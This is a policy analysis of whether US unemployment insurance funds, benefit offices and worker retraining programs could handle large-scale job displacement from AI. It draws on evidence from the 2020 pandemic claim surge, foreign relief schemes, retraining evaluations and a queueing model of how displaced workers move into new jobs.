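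Speed matters because taxes take time to respond. In both cases, AI displaces 48 million people as adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level, which adds about $305 billion in benefits on the middle assumptions. In the slow case, that is $21 billion a year for almost fifteen years, which states could pay for by collecting about a third more tax than they do now. In the fast case, it is $69 billion a year for a little over four years, and states would have to collect about twice as much tax as now even after spending all their reserves.

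### Who goes unpaid

The lowest estimates in the table are low because so few displaced workers would collect benefits. If only 28 percent collected, the fast case would leave almost 11 million people a year without benefits. In the middle estimate, half would collect, and their payments would stop after six months. Even then, workers who took a year to find a job would receive benefits for only a quarter of their combined weeks out of work.

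Florida and California show how limited coverage can protect a fund. Both tax only the first $7,000 of wages, but in 2020, 25 percent of unemployed workers in Florida received benefits, compared with 90 percent in California, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Florida has not needed a federal loan since then, while California still owes $21.4 billion. Other differences between the two states probably also contributed, including how long each kept businesses closed.

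A state can pay higher benefits and still keep its fund solvent. Raderman finds that states whose wage base automatically rises with wages have, on average, both higher benefits and larger reserves. But even a state with a healthy fund can leave workers without benefits. Oregon has the highest multiple in the country, at 2.46, yet thousands of workers there use up their benefits every month, according to The Daily Chronicle's *More Oregonians are using up their jobless benefits*.

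The hiring slump would cost the funds little, because workers generally need about a year of earnings to qualify for benefits, and most new graduates don't have that. Equitable Growth counts about 1.2 million high school graduates who joined the labor market in 2024, 1.2 million people who completed a bachelor's degree, and 352,000 who completed an associate's degree. The main cost to the funds would come from experienced workers taking longer to find jobs after ordinary layoffs. The funds could therefore look solvent throughout a hiring slump even if young people were doing badly.

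### Why the extra weeks may not arrive

The Extended Benefits program is meant to help when jobs are hard to find. It adds 13 or 20 weeks of benefits after regular benefits run out, and the federal government and the states each pay half (Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*). The program is an automatic stabilizer because it starts without a vote in Congress when a state's unemployment passes certain thresholds, called triggers.

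The trigger that applies in every state uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers who are claiming regular benefits. According to Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021) in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers*, the rate must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States may also adopt a second version, which requires 6 percent but no comparison with earlier years.

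Another optional trigger uses the ordinary unemployment rate, which includes people who receive no benefits. A state gets 13 extra weeks of benefits when its three-month average reaches 6.5 percent, or 20 when it reaches 8 percent. The rate must also be at least 110 percent of its level in the same period of either of the previous two years. Only ten states had this trigger before the pandemic, and about half of all states had it by early 2021. States with weak funds have a reason to avoid it because they would pay half the cost of the extra benefits.

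The comparison with earlier years can block extra weeks when unemployment rises slowly. If a state's rate goes from 6.3 percent to 6.5 and then 6.7 over two years, it passes the 6.5 percent threshold but is only 106 percent of its level two years earlier, so the extra weeks don't start. The comparison can also end the extra weeks too soon. If unemployment jumps from 4 to 9 percent and stays there, the extra weeks start, but they stop after two years because the rate is no longer higher than in either comparison year. In the last long slump, after 2007, Congress temporarily let states compare with three earlier years instead of two.

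The insured rate also falls as people stay unemployed for longer, because since 1980 it has left out anyone who has moved from regular to extended benefits. When Minnesota lost its extra weeks of benefits in December 2020, its official insured rate was 4.80 percent. Bell and colleagues calculated that it would have been 7.41 percent, and rising, if it had included people on extensions. From the fall of 2020, Extended Benefits ended early in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving them. In Arkansas they ended in October. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) put the state's unemployment rate at 7.0 percent that December but its insured rate at 2.60 percent.

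AI displacement might never push the insured unemployment rate to the 5 percent trigger. The national rate was 1.2 percent in June 2026. At the peak of the fast case, about 3.7 million people would join the 1.87 million already claiming if half of displaced workers collected for 26 weeks. Together they would make up 3.6 percent of the 155.5 million workers whose jobs are covered. The ordinary unemployment rate would then be above 8 percent if displaced workers took six months to find a job, and close to 13 percent if they took a year. States with the optional trigger would offer extra weeks, at least for a while, but in many other states benefits would still stop after 26 weeks or fewer.

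Congress could add weeks of benefits by passing an emergency law, as it has in past recessions. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, a Senate bill introduced in October 2026, would change the triggers for extended benefits and have the federal government pay their full cost.

### Can states simply borrow?

A low multiple is a poor guide to whether a state will pay regular benefits next month. Even Texas very likely will, because the federal government lends to any state that runs out of money. The federal loan account can also borrow, and it owed the Treasury's general fund $15 billion at the end of fiscal 2025. The middle estimate for the fast case, $95 billion a year, is far less than the federal government spent on its temporary programs in 2020 and 2021.

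But when reserves run low, employers later pay more tax and workers often get less. After the recession of 2007–09, 22 states faced federal tax penalties. Raderman cites a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of nine states that had cut their maximum number of weeks of benefits. These states were more likely to have federal loans, and officials in five of them said rebuilding the fund was a key reason for the cut. A federal loan also pays only for the benefits that state law already provides, so it doesn't help a worker in Florida after week 12 or a graduate who never qualified.

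Borrowing works best when a recession is short and the state can repay during the recovery. California took until 2018 to repay its debt from the 2007–09 recession, and had to borrow again two years later. In the slow case, displacement would stay above half its peak rate for almost twelve years. Federal tax penalties begin two to three years after a state borrows, so indebted states would raise taxes on employers, and perhaps cut weeks of benefits, while AI was still displacing millions of workers a year.

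## Could benefit offices pay everyone in time?

Even a state that can borrow all the money it needs has to decide, person by person, who should get it. In ordinary times most people receive their first payment within three weeks. In 2020 many waited months, although the federal government was covering most of the cost.

### From filing to payment

A worker files a claim online or by phone, listing recent employers and the dates of each job. The agency checks the worker's identity and searches federal databases, including a national list of new hires that shows whether the worker already has another job. Its computer then adds up the quarterly wages employers have reported to check whether the worker earned enough to qualify. If the records agree, these steps take little staff time.

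Next, the agency asks the last employer why the worker left and whether the firm is paying severance. If both sides describe a layoff, the claim can usually go through. If the employer says the worker quit or broke the rules, a trained official called an adjudicator has to hear both sides and apply state law. The worker must also be able to work, be available for work and be looking for a job, and must confirm this every week. Each weekly answer can raise a new question for the adjudicator, and anyone the state turns down can appeal.

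Queues form wherever staff have to step in, mostly for disputed job losses, identity mismatches, appeals and phone calls. People often call about late claims, and answering them takes staff away from deciding claims, which causes more delays and more calls.

The Department of Labor expects states to make 87 percent of first payments within 14 days, or within 21 days in states that pay from the first week of unemployment. A slow office also makes more mistakes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *Pandemic Programs Posed Challenges* (2022) that a state can't stop someone's benefits until it has heard that person's side. If the state finds a problem it can't resolve within about a week, it has to pay anyway.

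### Grants that follow past claims

The federal grants that pay for most of the staff depend largely on the number of claims. When unemployment is low, offices receive less money and cut staff. GAO found that the grants fell from about $3.2 billion in fiscal 2010 to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2019, a 32 percent drop after inflation. States began 2020 with the lowest administrative funding in fifty years, according to The Century Foundation's *States Still Challenged in Making Timely Unemployment Payments to Laid Off Workers*.

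This saves money in a long recovery, but it leaves offices with the fewest staff just before a recession. The grants can also be based on old data. Much of the fiscal 2022 allocation used figures from fiscal 2020. States can claim extra money once their workload passes a certain level, but by then the surge has started and they still have to hire and train people. Arizona normally spent six to eight weeks training an adjudicator. It cut this to five in the pandemic, so someone hired in the first week of April could start deciding claims in the second week of May.

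### What happened in 2020

Among six states GAO studied closely, Wyoming received 11 times as many regular claims from March to May 2020 as in the same months of 2019, and Florida received 26 times as many. Michigan received 34 times as many, counting claims from a new program for the self-employed. Florida nearly doubled its staff, but each worker still had about 14 times the usual number of claims. Minnesota officials applied the federal staffing formula to their workload and found they would need about 4,000 people, which they called impractical.

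Nearly every state's computer system crashed in April, according to Evermore. The best-known explanation is old technology. Many states were using systems from the 1970s and 1980s, some written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Massachusetts, which had moved its system to cloud servers in 2017, said the system handled the surge in regular claims without crashing.

However, new software did less for the people waiting. Five of GAO's six states had replaced their old systems before the pandemic, including Florida and Wyoming, where some callers waited eight hours or more. In the first year of the pandemic, Florida was one of only two states that paid a smaller share of claimants within three weeks than Ohio, which paid 43 percent, according to News 5 Cleveland's *U.S. report*. Across the country, states with modern systems started the program for the self-employed 8 days sooner on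 average than other states, and the program for extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner, a real gain but a small one compared with delays of several months.

GAO's *Transformation Needed* (2022) follows the Labor Department's figures on regular benefits through the next two years.

| Month | First payments made within 21 days |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 97% |
| June 2020 | 52% |
| April 2021 | 79% |
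| October 2021 | 52% |
| February 2022 | 63% |

The second low came in October 2021, months after new claims had dropped below 450,000 a week, partly because the department counts a claim as late in the month when the state finally pays it. An office that is clearing its oldest cases therefore looks worse while it catches up. But the backlog was real, since about 18 percent of people who got their first payment in February 2022 had waited more than ten weeks, compared with less than 1 percent in March 2020. The figures also leave out people who gave up on their claims.

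Appeals recovered even more slowly. The average wait for a decision rose from 25 days at the end of 2019 to 201 days at the end of 2022, according to CBPP's *Unemployment Insurance System Unprepared for Another Recession*, and in five states it was over a year. Even in fiscal 2023, only 69.1 percent of first payments were made on time (*Building Resilience* (2025)). A surge that lasted a few months slowed the offices for more than three years, and a second one in that period would have arrived before they had finished the work from the first.

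### Three new programs and a flat $600

While the claims were arriving, states had to set up the three temporary programs that Congress created on March 27, 2020: the $600 weekly supplement, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed and others outside the regular system, and extra weeks of benefits. States took an average of 25 days to make the first payment of the supplement, 38 days for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance and 50 days for the extra weeks. The Labor Department's inspector general called anything over 30 days unacceptable, because household bills come monthly. The department replied that a new benefit program normally takes at least 30 months to set up.

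The supplement and the extra weeks resembled programs from the 2007–09 recession, and some states could reuse the old code. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance had no such predecessor, and Arizona and Massachusetts had to build separate systems for it. States also had to establish that people did not qualify for regular benefits before paying them through the program. The average wait for a first payment from it was three days in New Hampshire and 60 in Nevada (CBS News).

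The rules also kept changing. Several states had asked applicants only once how the pandemic had put them out of work. In the fall, the Labor Department told those states that they needed a reason for every week of benefits. According to Evermore, the states then had to go back to everyone they had paid and treat those who didn't answer as overpaid, even people who had never received the notice.

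The $600 was flat because most state systems could not work out a different supplement for each person. A better-targeted program would have topped up each worker's benefit to a fixed share, or *replacement rate*, of his or her old wage:

supplement = (target rate × old weekly wage) − regular benefit

To make a flat payment, a state needs to know only whether the person received any benefit that week. Congress chose an amount that would bring the average worker close to full pay. The gap between benefits and wages was about the same in 2022, when the average benefit of $392 replaced a little less than 40 percent of the average wage, according to CBPP.

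Few workers earned the average wage, however, so the flat $600 supplement replaced more than the full wage for some and less for others. Someone who had earned $500 a week and qualified for $250 would receive $850, or 170 percent of the old wage. Someone who had earned $1,500 in a state that caps benefits at $500 would receive $1,100, or 73 percent. CBPP cites research by the economist Peter Ganong and colleagues finding that even with a $300 supplement, 48 percent of workers would get more than they had earned. The flat amount got money to people quickly, but it also gave critics their main argument, that benefits paid people to stay at home. GAO reviewed 30 studies of expanded benefits and concluded that the benefits had a limited effect on people's return to work.

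### Fraud

By May 2020, criminal groups were filing claims under stolen names. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was an easy target because self-employed claimants have no employer to tell the state that a claim is false. States under pressure also skipped safeguards, and the Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that 20 had not run required checks against federal databases. Some states temporarily stopped all payments while they looked for a way to block fraud, so honest claimants waited longer.

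In 2023 GAO estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department objected that the model "likely overestimates" fraud and disputed how GAO sampled payments, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). States had identified only $5.3 billion as fraud and had recovered $1.2 billion of it. The $5.3 billion figure is surely too low, since it includes only cases that someone noticed and proved. GAO's low estimate exceeds the combined balance of all 53 state unemployment funds at the start of 2026.

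Still, by Evermore's count, about 53 million people received some $850 billion, though a few of the 53 million may be stolen identities. CBPP credits the benefits with keeping about 5 million people out of poverty in 2020. Even if GAO's highest estimate is right, 85 percent of the money went out without fraud, through offices that had never run anything on this scale. The program worked as emergency relief for the country, but it largely failed families who needed rent money in May and got it in August.

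### Germany, Britain and Togo

Germany met the same shock with *Kurzarbeit*, a long-standing short-time work scheme in which firms cut hours rather than jobs. The firm normally pays workers 60 percent of the after-tax wages they have lost, or 67 percent if they are parents, and the Federal Employment Agency reimburses the firm. In March 2020 parliament loosened the conditions in a single day, and by April about 6 million people were on the scheme, four times the 2009 peak.

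Britain had nothing like it. On March 20, 2020, the government announced its furlough scheme. It offered to pay 80 percent of wages, up to £2,500 a month, for workers whom firms kept on but could not use. Employers could claim from April 20. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, ran the scheme because employers already sent it pay records for nearly every employee each time they ran the payroll.

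Togo was even faster, despite having far fewer records. Its Novissi program paid informal workers, such as market traders and motorcycle-taxi drivers, about $20 a month through their mobile phones. People applied through a text menu that works on basic phones, and software looked up their occupation and home district in a recently updated voter register. Successful applicants could receive the money within minutes.

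| | Time to launch | Reached | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, short-time work | Already running | About 6 million workers in April 2020 | The agency pays first and audits firms afterwards |
| Britain, furlough | 31 days from announcement to first claims | 11.7 million jobs by September 2021 | About 5 percent lost to error and fraud, by the tax authority's estimate |
| Togo, Novissi | About 10 days of building | More than 800,000 people | Missed people with no voter card or an outdated occupation |

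All three relied on a list that existed before the crisis. Britain accepted only employees whom the firm had reported to the tax authority by March 19, the day before the announcement, so nobody could invent staff to claim for. As a result, some people who had just changed jobs got nothing. Employers also did much of the administrative work. About 1.3 million of them claimed for the 11.7 million jobs, so a single application covered nine jobs on average, while an American office had to examine each worker separately. The rules were simple enough for a computer to apply, because eligibility did not depend on why each person had lost work.

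The voter register worked less well when Togo extended Novissi to poor rural areas, because it did not show who was poor. Researchers led by Emily Aiken instead estimated poverty from satellite images and mobile-phone records, as they reported in *Nature* in 2022. Their method missed 4 to 21 percent fewer of the poor than choosing recipients by district or region would have. It missed 9 to 35 percent more than using a complete register of households would have, but Togo had no such register.

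The United States could copy some of this. State agencies already hold wage records, but employers update them only once a quarter, and each state keeps its own. Many states also have short-time work, though Evermore suggests that few employers knew about it in 2020. But neither scheme suits AI displacement well, because both keep workers attached to a job until the work returns. Their delivery method would still be useful, especially an up-to-date record of what each worker earned.

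### Benefit offices in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to fight fraud, speed up payments and make benefits easier to claim, but it took back half in 2023. On May 22, 2025, the department ended every grant still active in the program, according to its *ARPA Grant Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Wisconsin's labor department puts the total for those grants at $675 million across more than 30 states and territories.

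The Labor Department told Axios that states had "squandered" the money on "bureaucratic and wasteful projects" (*White House cuts aid for state unemployment systems*, 2025). The complaint had some basis. The department's inspector general found that it had not made sure that $219 million in grants meant to make benefits easier to access led to any improvement (*ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements in Access*, 2025). But the department was responsible for overseeing those grants, and the cuts went well beyond them. Wisconsin lost $29 million, including $6.3 million for preventing fraud and nearly $4.5 million for identity checks and a better application process.

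States had also been slow to spend the money. Andrew Stettner, who had worked on the program at the Labor Department, told Axios that by December 2024 they had spent only $2 million of the $204 million for computer systems, because most were still planning and choosing suppliers. Congress had approved the money nearly four years earlier.

Replacing a benefit system can take many years, as it did in New York. The state's old system dated from the 1970s and 1980s, did not work on smartphones and required employers to fax in some documents, according to *NY unemployment recipients brace for delays during system upgrade* (Campbell and Chen, 2026). The state began the upgrade by 2017, was delayed by the pandemic and spent about $188 million. It planned to shut down the whole system for nine to twelve days in November 2026 to make the switch, when about 106,000 people a week were claiming. The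 new system has since launched and lets people file and follow their claims online, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *New York launches upgraded unemployment insurance system* (2026). New York could shut the system down because so few people were claiming, which was not the case in April 2020.

Benefit offices with modern software still need staff. Massachusetts's system held up well in 2020, but the state auditor issued a harsh report on its unemployment agency in September 2026. One caller in four had waited an hour or more (Castellani, 2026, *State audit faults state's unemployment assistance department on hold times*). The agency's performance later fell to a record low while the job market was fairly stable (Wolman, 2026, *Mass. unemployment agency 'mismanaged' call center performance, 'failed' to quickly pay claimants*).

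Budgets make it hard to hire. Since 2004 the cost of running Wisconsin's program has risen by about 30 percent, while its federal grant has shrunk slightly. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Financial Outlook* (2026) projects a deficit of $15.1 million a year from fiscal 2029. Closing it would cost about $5.88 a year per employee. The state can't use the record balance in its benefit fund to close the deficit, because federal law reserves that money for benefits.

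The Trump administration is also pressing states to check claims more strictly. In June 2026 it threatened to withhold money from those that do too little about fraud (Viviani, 2026, *Trump administration warns governors to crack down on unemployment insurance*). Stricter checks may well be justified after the losses of 2020, but without more staff or better data they also make the queue longer. Few people notice while claims are so low. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* attributes the lack of headlines about the system to fewer people relying on it, not to better service.

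### How the offices would cope with AI job losses

The sudden case would overwhelm benefit offices again. The worst week of 2020 brought 29 times as many claims as an ordinary week in 2026, and no agency could keep enough trained staff for that. Some things would go better, because the number of states with a modernized tax or benefit system rose from 23 in 2019 to 31 in 2022, some of the code for emergency programs still exists, and states know far more about identity theft. The computers would probably crash less often, but disputed claims would still wait for adjudicators. If the cause were a long outage of an AI service that employers depended on, most of the jobs would return, and a furlough scheme would suit the problem well, though the United States would first have to build one.

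In the fast case, if half of the displaced workers filed claims, weekly claims would peak at about 353,000, almost exactly the average from 1967 to 2019. Offices coped with that load for decades, but they now have budgets for about 210,000 claims a week, and in the steepest year of the fast case the weekly total would grow by almost a fifth.

How long people waited would depend on how far staffing lagged behind claims. If offices could decide only as many claims as had arrived a year earlier, they would fall further behind every week, and by the peak about 7 million claims would be waiting, or five months' work. With a lag of three months, the backlog would be about 1.9 million claims, or five weeks' work. Overtime and simpler procedures would reduce both backlogs.

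The claims could also be harder to decide. When a restaurant closes, it is clear why the staff lost their jobs. A firm that adopts AI may offer buyouts, cut hours, stop renewing contracts or dismiss people who can't keep up with the new tools. An adjudicator then has to judge whether a worker who took a buyout quit voluntarily, or whether a translator must accept a job in a warehouse. If each of these claims took twice as long as an ordinary one, the peak workload would equal 496,000 ordinary claims a week. People would also stay on benefits longer, and staff would have to check a new form from each of them every week.

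Benefit offices could use AI for tasks such as reading documents, answering questions about late payments and drafting simple decisions. This would help most with routine claims, which already need the least staff time. Fraudsters would have the same tools, and people would still have to hear appeals when the software was wrong.

In the slow case, if half of displaced workers filed, claims would rise by only about 2 percent a year, slowly enough for even the present grants to keep up.

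A hiring slump with few layoffs would strain benefit offices later. Few layoffs mean few claims, so federal grants shrink and experienced adjudicators leave or retire without being replaced. If firms that had stopped hiring then began to lay people off, the claims would arrive when the offices were smallest, as they did in March 2020.

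## Can retraining expand as fast as jobs disappear?

Unemployment benefits give people time to find another job, but the United States does little to train them for a different occupation. Levy Yeyati reports that 37,119 dislocated workers received training under the main federal program in program year 2024. Dislocated workers are, broadly, people who have lost a job and are unlikely to find another in the same field. At the peak of the slow case, that many people would be displaced every three days.

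### A budget with no design event

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 pays for job centers across the country. Most visitors only get help with their job search, but some receive a voucher for a course at a community college or private training school. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) puts the number of vouchers for low-income adults and dislocated workers at about 200,000 a year. The vouchers cost $500 million a year, or $2,500 each. Federal Pell Grants for low-income students cost $25 billion a year, some of which also pays for retraining.

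Congress sets federal funding for job training each year. The Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026) lists $876 million for adults, $1.4 billion for dislocated workers and $948 million for young people, which together equal about a hundredth of 1 percent of GDP. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses a wider measure that includes job-search help and subsidized jobs. By that measure, annual spending in the years before the pandemic was roughly 0.1 percent of GDP in the United States, a little over 1 percent in Sweden and about 2 percent in Denmark. Subsidized jobs for people with disabilities make up much of the Danish total, so the figures overstate the difference in training spending.

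Unlike state unemployment funds, which have a standard based on past recessions, the training budget isn't sized for any particular shock. A formula divides $1.1 billion of the money for dislocated workers among the states, according to each state's share of the country's unemployed, "excess" unemployed and long-term unemployed. Allocations for the year that began in July 2026 use data from October 2024 to September 2025. Because the formula uses shares, a recession that raised unemployment equally everywhere would not increase any state's funding. A state hit harder than the others would get more, but its share of the money can grow by at most 30 percent a year. If its share of unemployment doubled, its funding would take three years to catch up.

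The department also holds back $297 million, largely for grants to areas with big layoffs. If it spent all of this on vouchers at the average price, it could train about 119,000 people, the number displaced in three days at the peak of the fast case.

In the last long slump, the workforce budget shrank even as more people needed help. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports that funding in 2012 was the lowest in more than a decade, although unemployment averaged about 8 percent. Many local areas ran out of money for training. The current budget is not secure either. For 2026, the White House proposed replacing the state grants with a single $2.97 billion grant, according to the National Skills Coalition, an advocacy group, but Congress kept them.

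### A program for workers displaced by imports

For decades, workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition could get more generous help from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress set up in its modern form in 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) explains how it worked. A group of laid-off workers, or their union, employer or state agency, petitioned the Labor Department, where investigators decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. If they certified the group, its members could get free training, as well as weekly payments once their unemployment benefits ran out. The benefits and payments together could last 130 weeks, long enough to complete a two-year degree. In fiscal 2021, 51 percent of participants received training, compared with only about 5 percent of people who use the main program,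 according to Jacobs and Canedy.

The law that authorized Trade Adjustment Assistance had an expiry date. In July 2021 eligibility narrowed to production workers, so new groups of service workers could no longer apply. On July 1, 2022, the Department of Labor had to stop certifying petitions. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were awaiting investigations the law no longer allowed, according to the United Steelworkers' *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). A year later Connecticut was still telling workers that the department could not accept new petitions.

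An AI version of the program would have to certify far more people. In 2021 the department approved 801 petitions covering about 107,000 workers (the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Why Did Congress Let This Successful Job Retraining Program Expire*). If the average petition covered the same number of workers, the fast case would produce more than 2,000 petitions a week at its peak. Each petition would probably also be harder to investigate. Trade statistics can show whether imports of a product rose as a factory's sales fell, but an insurer that cuts its claims department after buying AI software might have cut it anyway.

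### Does retraining raise earnings?

People who sign up for training differ from people who don't, so comparing their later earnings can mislead. The Labor Department therefore commissioned a randomized trial of its adult and dislocated-worker programs. Mathematica enrolled more than 35,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen areas, most of them in 2012, and assigned each person to one of three groups. The first could use every service, including training vouchers. The second could get one-on-one help from staff, but no vouchers for 15 months. The third had only basic services, such as the job center's computers and job listings.

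Help from staff raised earnings. In surveys, the second group reported earning $7,100, or 20 percent, more than the third over 30 months. Employers' wage reports showed a smaller gain of $3,300, or 7 percent, over 36 months. Both gains are surprisingly large, since the second group received on average only 27 more minutes of individual help. Mathematica suggests that counselors may have steered people in that group toward courses that led to a recognized credential.

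Vouchers brought no detectable gain on top of this. *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) calls the evidence on training "inconclusive" but says it "suggests it was not effective". The trial had little chance of producing a firmer result because 50 percent of the first group took a course, but so did 41 percent of the second group, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. If each additional trainee had earned $1,000 more a quarter, the first group's average would have risen by only $90, on earnings of roughly $4,000. More worryingly, only 41 percent of voucher-eligible people who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

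Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance disagree more sharply. In 2012 Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates compared participants with similar laid-off workers who had claimed unemployment benefits. The participants were still earning less four years later, and the evaluators estimated the program's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. But *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, found that workers in groups approved for the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers in groups that were denied. Hyman could make this comparison because some of the department's investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and groups were assigned to investigators almost at random.

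Hyman's comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on who chose to train. Workers who choose a long training program may have worse prospects than those who don't. The comparison also covers ten years, enough time for trainees to make up the wages they lost while studying. But the yearly earnings gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on retraining workers whose old jobs AI could affect. The study matched people who trained under the federal workforce program with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Many of these workers had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks, according to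 an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). Most of the gain came from moving into occupations that AI affects less. In the study's first version, people who aimed for AI-intensive work gained 29 percent less than other exposed workers who trained.

These numbers are probably too optimistic for a large wave of displacement. Hyman and colleagues included only people with earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three after it, so their sample leaves out anyone who trained and then found no job. Caseworkers also decide who gets training, and may pick people with better prospects. The gains came mostly from years when employers were short of workers, but an earlier review they cite, of more than 200 evaluations, suggested that training programs help more in weak labor markets. It is therefore unclear how a recession would affect the gains, though the weak result from the 2012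 trial fits Hyman and colleagues' finding better.

Training works best when employers help design it. Sheila Maguire and colleagues ran a randomized trial of three sector programs, each of which trained people for a particular local industry, and reported in *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (2010) that participants earned about 18 percent more over two years. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviewed several such trials and found gains of 12 to 34 percent. Jacobs and Canedy find the highest success rates among apprentices, but apprenticeships make up only 2 percent of training under the federal act. Sector programs are hard to expand quickly because they screen applicants carefully and depend on employers who have jobs to fill.

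### Helping some job seekers at others' expense

Most of these evaluations would not detect whether trainees take jobs that other people would have got. When that happens, evaluators see the trainees' higher earnings, but total employment hasn't changed.

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested whether helping some job seekers in France hurt others. Their experiment offered intensive job-search help to young, educated people who had been out of work for some time. They varied the share offered help across 235 local areas, from nobody to everybody, and chose the recipients within each area at random. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't, partly because those who weren't did worse than similar people in areas with no program. This harm was greatest where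 jobs were scarce, and the recipients' advantage soon faded. The program therefore created few additional jobs, if any.

Some of the gain from staff help in the American trial may have come about the same way, since unemployment was high then too. Competition for the remaining jobs would be fiercer in the fast case.

### How a longer queue slows everyone in it

Levy Yeyati's model, which also supplied the slow and fast cases, describes what happens when people lose their jobs faster than the economy can move them into new ones. The number who complete the move each year is

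M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of displaced workers who are still retraining or looking for a job. Z is capacity, the most workers who could move into new jobs in a year, however many were waiting. ρ (rho) is the rate at which each worker would do so without a queue, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Levy Yeyati uses federal training records to set ρ at 1.26 a year, which means the move would take nine and a half months on average.

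When few people are waiting, M is close to ρU, and everybody moves at nearly full speed. As U grows, the exponential term shrinks toward zero and M levels off at Z. Each person's chance of completing the move in a given year is M divided by U, so every newcomer lowers everyone else's chance. The paper's main scenario sets the capacity, Z, at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, or about 4.5 million people.

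| People waiting | Complete the move each year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 590,000 | 10 months |
| 5 million | 3.4 million | 18 months |
| 20 million | 4.4 million | 4.5 years |

Some people give up before they reach the front of the retraining queue. In the model, each worker occasionally gets a chance to leave the labor force, for example by retiring or claiming disability insurance. The worker compares this with the value of staying, which depends mostly on future wages. A longer queue delays those wages, and they may also be lower because many retrained people enter the same occupations at once. If leaving looks better, the worker leaves permanently.

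Levy Yeyati uses two sources to set people's willingness to leave the labor force. A January 2024 Census Bureau survey of displaced workers implies that about 8 percent leave, ranging from 4 percent of those under 35 to 18 percent of those 55 and over. In research on people who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks, an extra ten weeks of benefits reduced the share who left each month by about half a percentage point.

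With these settings, shortening the transition from 14.6 to 4.4 years raises the share of displaced workers who leave for good from 8.0 to 26.0 percent. In today's workforce, that means about 14 million people instead of about 4 million. Only the 26 percent figure is a prediction, because Levy Yeyati adjusts the model to give 8 percent in the slow case. With half as much capacity, the same shortening raises the share from 24.4 to 45.3 percent.

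The exact shares depend on how people make a difficult decision, but the bottleneck follows from simple arithmetic. As AI goes from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual adoption, it displaces 28 percent of the workforce. The economy can return at most about 2.6 percent of the workforce to jobs each year, so it could return as much as 38 percent if that rise in adoption takes 14.6 years, but only about 11.6 percent if it takes 4.4. In the faster case, 16.4 percent of the workforce, or about 28 million people, would either still be waiting or have given up. Clearing that backlog would take another six years even if nobody else lost a job.

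### What faster adoption costs

Faster adoption also brings AI's benefits sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that AI would eventually have to raise labor productivity by 12.0 percent for the faster transition to be worth its extra costs, if only market output counts. That threshold falls to 7.2 percent if the free time gained by people who stop working is worth 58 percent of the earnings they give up. The paper derives total gains of 4.1 and 9.4 percent from the low and high cases of a 2024 OECD study, so only the high case would justify the faster transition, and only if free time is counted.

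This threshold may be easier to meet than it sounds. If AI did 35 percent of labor tasks and the economy produced the same output with the remaining labor, output per worker would rise by more than half, before subtracting the cost of the AI. The gain would be as small as 7 or 12 percent only if AI cost nearly as much as the workers it replaced, or if much of the freed labor went unused. However, the calculation gives no extra weight to displaced workers' losses, so society as a whole could break even while millions of these workers ended up poorer.

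Each displaced worker also lengthens the queue for others. At the peak of the slow case, Levy Yeyati puts this cost at 1.29 years of average earnings, on top of the 1.22 years lost through the worker's own move. Five years later, the cost to others is 0.46 years. A firm that replaces staff with AI doesn't bear this cost, so it may replace them at the peak even when society would be better off if it waited.

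### How much capacity is there?

The results in Levy Yeyati's paper depend heavily on retraining capacity, which nobody has measured. The main scenario sets capacity equal to peak displacement in the slow case, so capacity is sufficient in that case by assumption.

Capacity in the model covers every route back to work, including finding a job without help and learning on the job. In the main scenario, it is 4.5 million workers a year. The 37,119 dislocated workers who trained under the federal act are less than 1 percent of that number, so nearly all of the capacity has to come from elsewhere. In ordinary times, US employers hire more than 60 million people a year. If one in seven of those hires could go to a worker displaced by AI, capacity would be about twice the main scenario's figure. But many of those hires are people moving between similar jobs, and employers who are replacing staff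 with AI may hire fewer people.

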